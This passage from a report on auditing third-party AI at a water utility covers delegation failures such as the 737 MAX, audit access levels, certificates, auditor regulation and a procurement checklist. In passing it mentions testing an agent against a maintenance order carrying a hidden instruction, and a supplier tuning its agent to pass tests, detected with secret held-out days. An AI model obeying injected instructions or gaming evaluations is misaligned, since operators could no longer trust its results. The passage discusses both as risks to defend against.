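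A provider remains liable for a false self-assessment, and national authorities can inspect the assessment later, but customers may have drunk unsafe water by then. The Commission can extend outside assessment to infrastructure without a new law, after considering how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough assessors. It may struggle to judge how well self-assessment prevents harm because the Act's incident reports leave out near misses. Self-assessment could look effective when relays were catching the AI system's errors.

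Nuclear regulators have to be satisfied before a plant runs. A British nuclear site needs a licence, which lets the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) require its agreement before the operator makes important modifications. American operators can make minor changes without approval, but they need it for any change that would more than minimally increase the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions. Even so, ONR examines only a sample of each safety case, and the operator remains responsible for all of it.

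Water regulators could not easily copy this. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If a tenth of them adopted one AI system each and an inspector spent a week checking each AI system, the work would occupy about 100 inspectors for a year. It would make more sense to require advance approval only where an AI acts alone and no separate device can stop it from causing serious harm.

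### How Boeing checked the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated part of its certification work to aircraft makers. Boeing paid the salaries of the employees, known as authorised representatives, who checked its designs on the agency's behalf.

The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

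A US House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that several authorised representatives had known about a 2012 simulator test and had not reported it to the FAA. In that test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee also cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of the representatives who responded had perceived undue pressure.

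During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far the software could move part of the tail, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the software to assess Boeing's work independently. The crashes began with faulty requirements, as Bloomfield and Rushby say, but delegation helps explain why nobody outside the company caught the fault.

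The case does not show that delegation always fails. A committee appointed by the US transport secretary judged the FAA's delegation system effective in January 2020, and flying had become very safe during the decades in which the FAA used it. A manufacturer's engineers also know the design better than any outside inspector could. Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individuals who act for it, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

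Aldermere should let the chemist who reviews the dosing model report concerns to the drinking-water regulator without a manager's permission. It should also tell reviewers about every change made after their review, since approval of a weak version is little reason to trust a more powerful one.

### What an auditor can learn from each kind of access

An auditor who sees only documents can answer far fewer questions than one who can run the system. For Aldermere's agent, the difference might look like this:

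| Access | A question it can answer | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Does the supplier have a procedure for testing each change? | Nobody follows the procedure |
| Query access | Does the agent draft acceptable schedules for past days? | Customers receive a different version |
| Logs and change records | Which version ran last night, and did anyone test it first? | Some events never reached the log |
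| Test environment | What happens if two pumps fail and a maintenance order contains a hidden instruction? | The simulated plant leaves out something important |
| Weights and training records | Did the developer train the model on the days used to test it? | The model has a weakness that nobody knows how to find |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. At the lowest level, an auditor spends a few weeks querying one system and reading selected documents. Such an audit can reveal dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests, but the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust.

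At the next level, which takes months, the auditor repeats some of the supplier's own tests, interviews staff and confirms that the system being examined is the one customers use. This can expose carelessness and selective reporting if the samples are representative. Suppose the supplier made 100 changes last year and failed to test five of them. An auditor who examined 20 at random would have a 32% chance of missing all five. Examining 45 would reduce that chance to 5%.

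At the third level, auditors work with the company for years, can inspect every model from the inside and may investigate anything that concerns them. At the highest level, they assume that the company may be trying to deceive them, so they also carry out surprise inspections and check the hardware. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered neither level feasible. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI and would gain business from the proposal, though they are open about what each level would miss.

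Aldermere's dosing model is much easier to audit. The utility holds the weights, the training data and every past decision, so a competent outsider could rerun five years of decisions in a day or two. Deep access is therefore already realistic for small models that control equipment, where it matters most.

The tests themselves may be poor at any level of access. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Suppliers also keep changing their models, so Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to include the model version and settings it depends on, and to expire when either changes.

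### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A supplier may offer a certificate showing that it complies with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its work. The certifier checks, for example, that the supplier assesses risks, assigns responsibility for them and reviews its own performance.

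The certifier does not measure how often a particular model is wrong. Suppose one supplier's agent drafts two bad schedules in every 100 and another's drafts 20. Both suppliers could hold the certificate if they followed their procedures and recorded their results. The certificate is some evidence that a supplier will notice and deal with problems, which matters over a long contract. Aldermere should read the scope printed on the certificate, because it may cover only one of the supplier's products or offices.

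Someone also has to check the certifier. In Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS, does this through accreditation. UKAS has been developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes a different kind of service, offered by the standards body BSI, that examines an AI system's algorithms, models and datasets to see whether the system performs as intended. A report of this kind would be more useful to Aldermere than a management certificate, if it covered the right version of the system.

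### New rules for auditors

The British roadmap counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, but says the quality of what they sell is unclear. Certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issues them. The government considered certifying auditing methods, accrediting firms, and building a profession with qualifications for individuals. It chose to start with the profession, because technical standards were too immature for the other two. Certifying a method now could falsely suggest that experts agree on it.

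A year later, a consortium was working on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information auditors need, according to techUK's *One year on*. The government has also put £10.5 million into a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (Horton, 2026, *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*). Better measurement could eventually help a utility, but the roadmap leaves out certification of AI products, so it will not produce a list of approved dosing models.

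American efforts focus on the companies that build the most capable models. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes laws passed in 2026. Illinois requires these developers to have an independent audit every year. California is creating standards for auditors and a register that they must join before doing any AI audit, and Virginia is studying a licensing scheme. OpenAI has backed a measure that would require independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

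In early December 2026, the White House announced that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX would each hire an external auditor by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The companies will also hire the auditors themselves. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors avoid relying on any one client for much of their income and that their pay never depend on the result. They add that this may not be enough, because an auditor could still expect a favourable report to bring more work.

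The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. The more immediate danger for an operator is assuming that an audit covered more than it did. The Illinois law is mainly about catastrophic risks, and an audit that finds a model cannot help build a weapon provides no evidence about its pump schedules. Such an audit could still be useful to Aldermere if it showed that the developer protected the model's weights and kept honest records of changes, which no waterworks could establish by itself.

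### Secrecy, cost and shared assessment

Suppliers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Leaked weights could put a developer out of business, and a leaked list of weaknesses would help attackers. An auditor can work on the supplier's premises under a confidentiality agreement, then give the full report to the customer and regulator and publish a summary. Secure computing environments can also let an auditor test a model without copying it, while hiding the test questions from the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the non-profit OpenMined, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

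Cost is a harder problem. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at their lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and one at the next level $1 million or more. Aldermere's dosing model saves about 9,900 kilograms of chlorine a year, worth $19,800 at $2 a kilogram, so a $300,000 audit would cost as much as the model saves in about 15 years.

Qualified people are scarce too. The UK government found that auditors need to understand AI, risk, regulation and the sector they work in, and that firms mostly train them in-house because little practical training is available. Few people understand both machine learning and chlorine chemistry, so Aldermere would do better to hire a specialist in each and have them work together.

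Utilities that use the same product can share much of the work of checking the evidence. Participants in CSET's workshop suggested expanding mutual assistance between operators, including vetting products for one another. If 50 utilities split a $600,000 audit of the agent equally, each would pay $12,000. The utilities would also be the auditor's clients, so the auditor would have less reason to please the supplier.

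Banks already have a model for checking suppliers' evidence. Under European banking guidelines from 2019, several customers of one supplier can organise a pooled audit, and banks that outsource a critical function should not rely solely on the supplier's certificates.

Pooling also makes rare failures easier to find. If the agent drafts a dangerous schedule on one day in 1,000, Aldermere's 200 test days have only an 18% chance of including one. Fifty utilities with 200 days each would almost certainly find several, unless the failure depended on something specific to one plant, so each utility would still need a local test. A mistake in the shared audit would affect all 50 utilities, so a second assessor should repeat part of the work.

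For the dosing model, Aldermere could start by exchanging reviewers with a neighbouring utility. An engineer who had spent years on a different river might ask on the first morning about warm storms. The exchange would take a few days of staff time, and seems a better use of a small budget than a certificate. Two friendly utilities might go easy on each other, so the reviewer should send a copy of the findings to the regulator.

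### What Aldermere should ask for before signing

Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, recommend that the buyer and supplier build the assurance case together. They found that government buyers often understand the product less well than the supplier, who may also have more bargaining power. A waterworks is in much the same position, and its bargaining power is greatest before it signs. For the agent, Aldermere should ask for:

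| Evidence | How Aldermere can check it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The model version, settings and outside companies on which the agent depends | Have the supplier freeze them for the whole test | The supplier will not say what it is selling |
| Schedules for 200 past days | Keep 50 of the days secret until the test | Results are much worse on the secret days |
| Known failures, including those at other utilities | Telephone two customers that Aldermere chooses | The supplier knows of none |
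| Last year's changes, with the test done for each | Examine a random sample | A change reached customers untested |
| A complete trace of one schedule | Choose the schedule during a meeting and allow one day | The prompt or model version is missing |
| Every outage in the past year, with its length | Compare the list with other customers' records | The supplier gives only an annual average |
| Audit reports and certificates | Read the scope, version and date, and find out who paid | They cover a different product |

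The secret days guard against a supplier that has adjusted its agent to suit the test. Suppose the agent produces acceptable schedules on 147 of the 150 days the supplier has seen (98%), but on only 45 of the 50 secret days. If its true success rate were 98%, it would fail on five or more of the secret days in only about one in 300 tests. Aldermere should then ignore the 98% figure and find out what went wrong on the five secret days when the agent failed.

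The contract should require the supplier to provide fresh evidence whenever it changes the model.

The supplier may refuse some of these requests. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company withholds access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. Aldermere could do the same and judge the agent as if the missing evidence were unfavorable. It might still buy the agent to draft schedules, but it should not let the agent set the chlorine target by itself.
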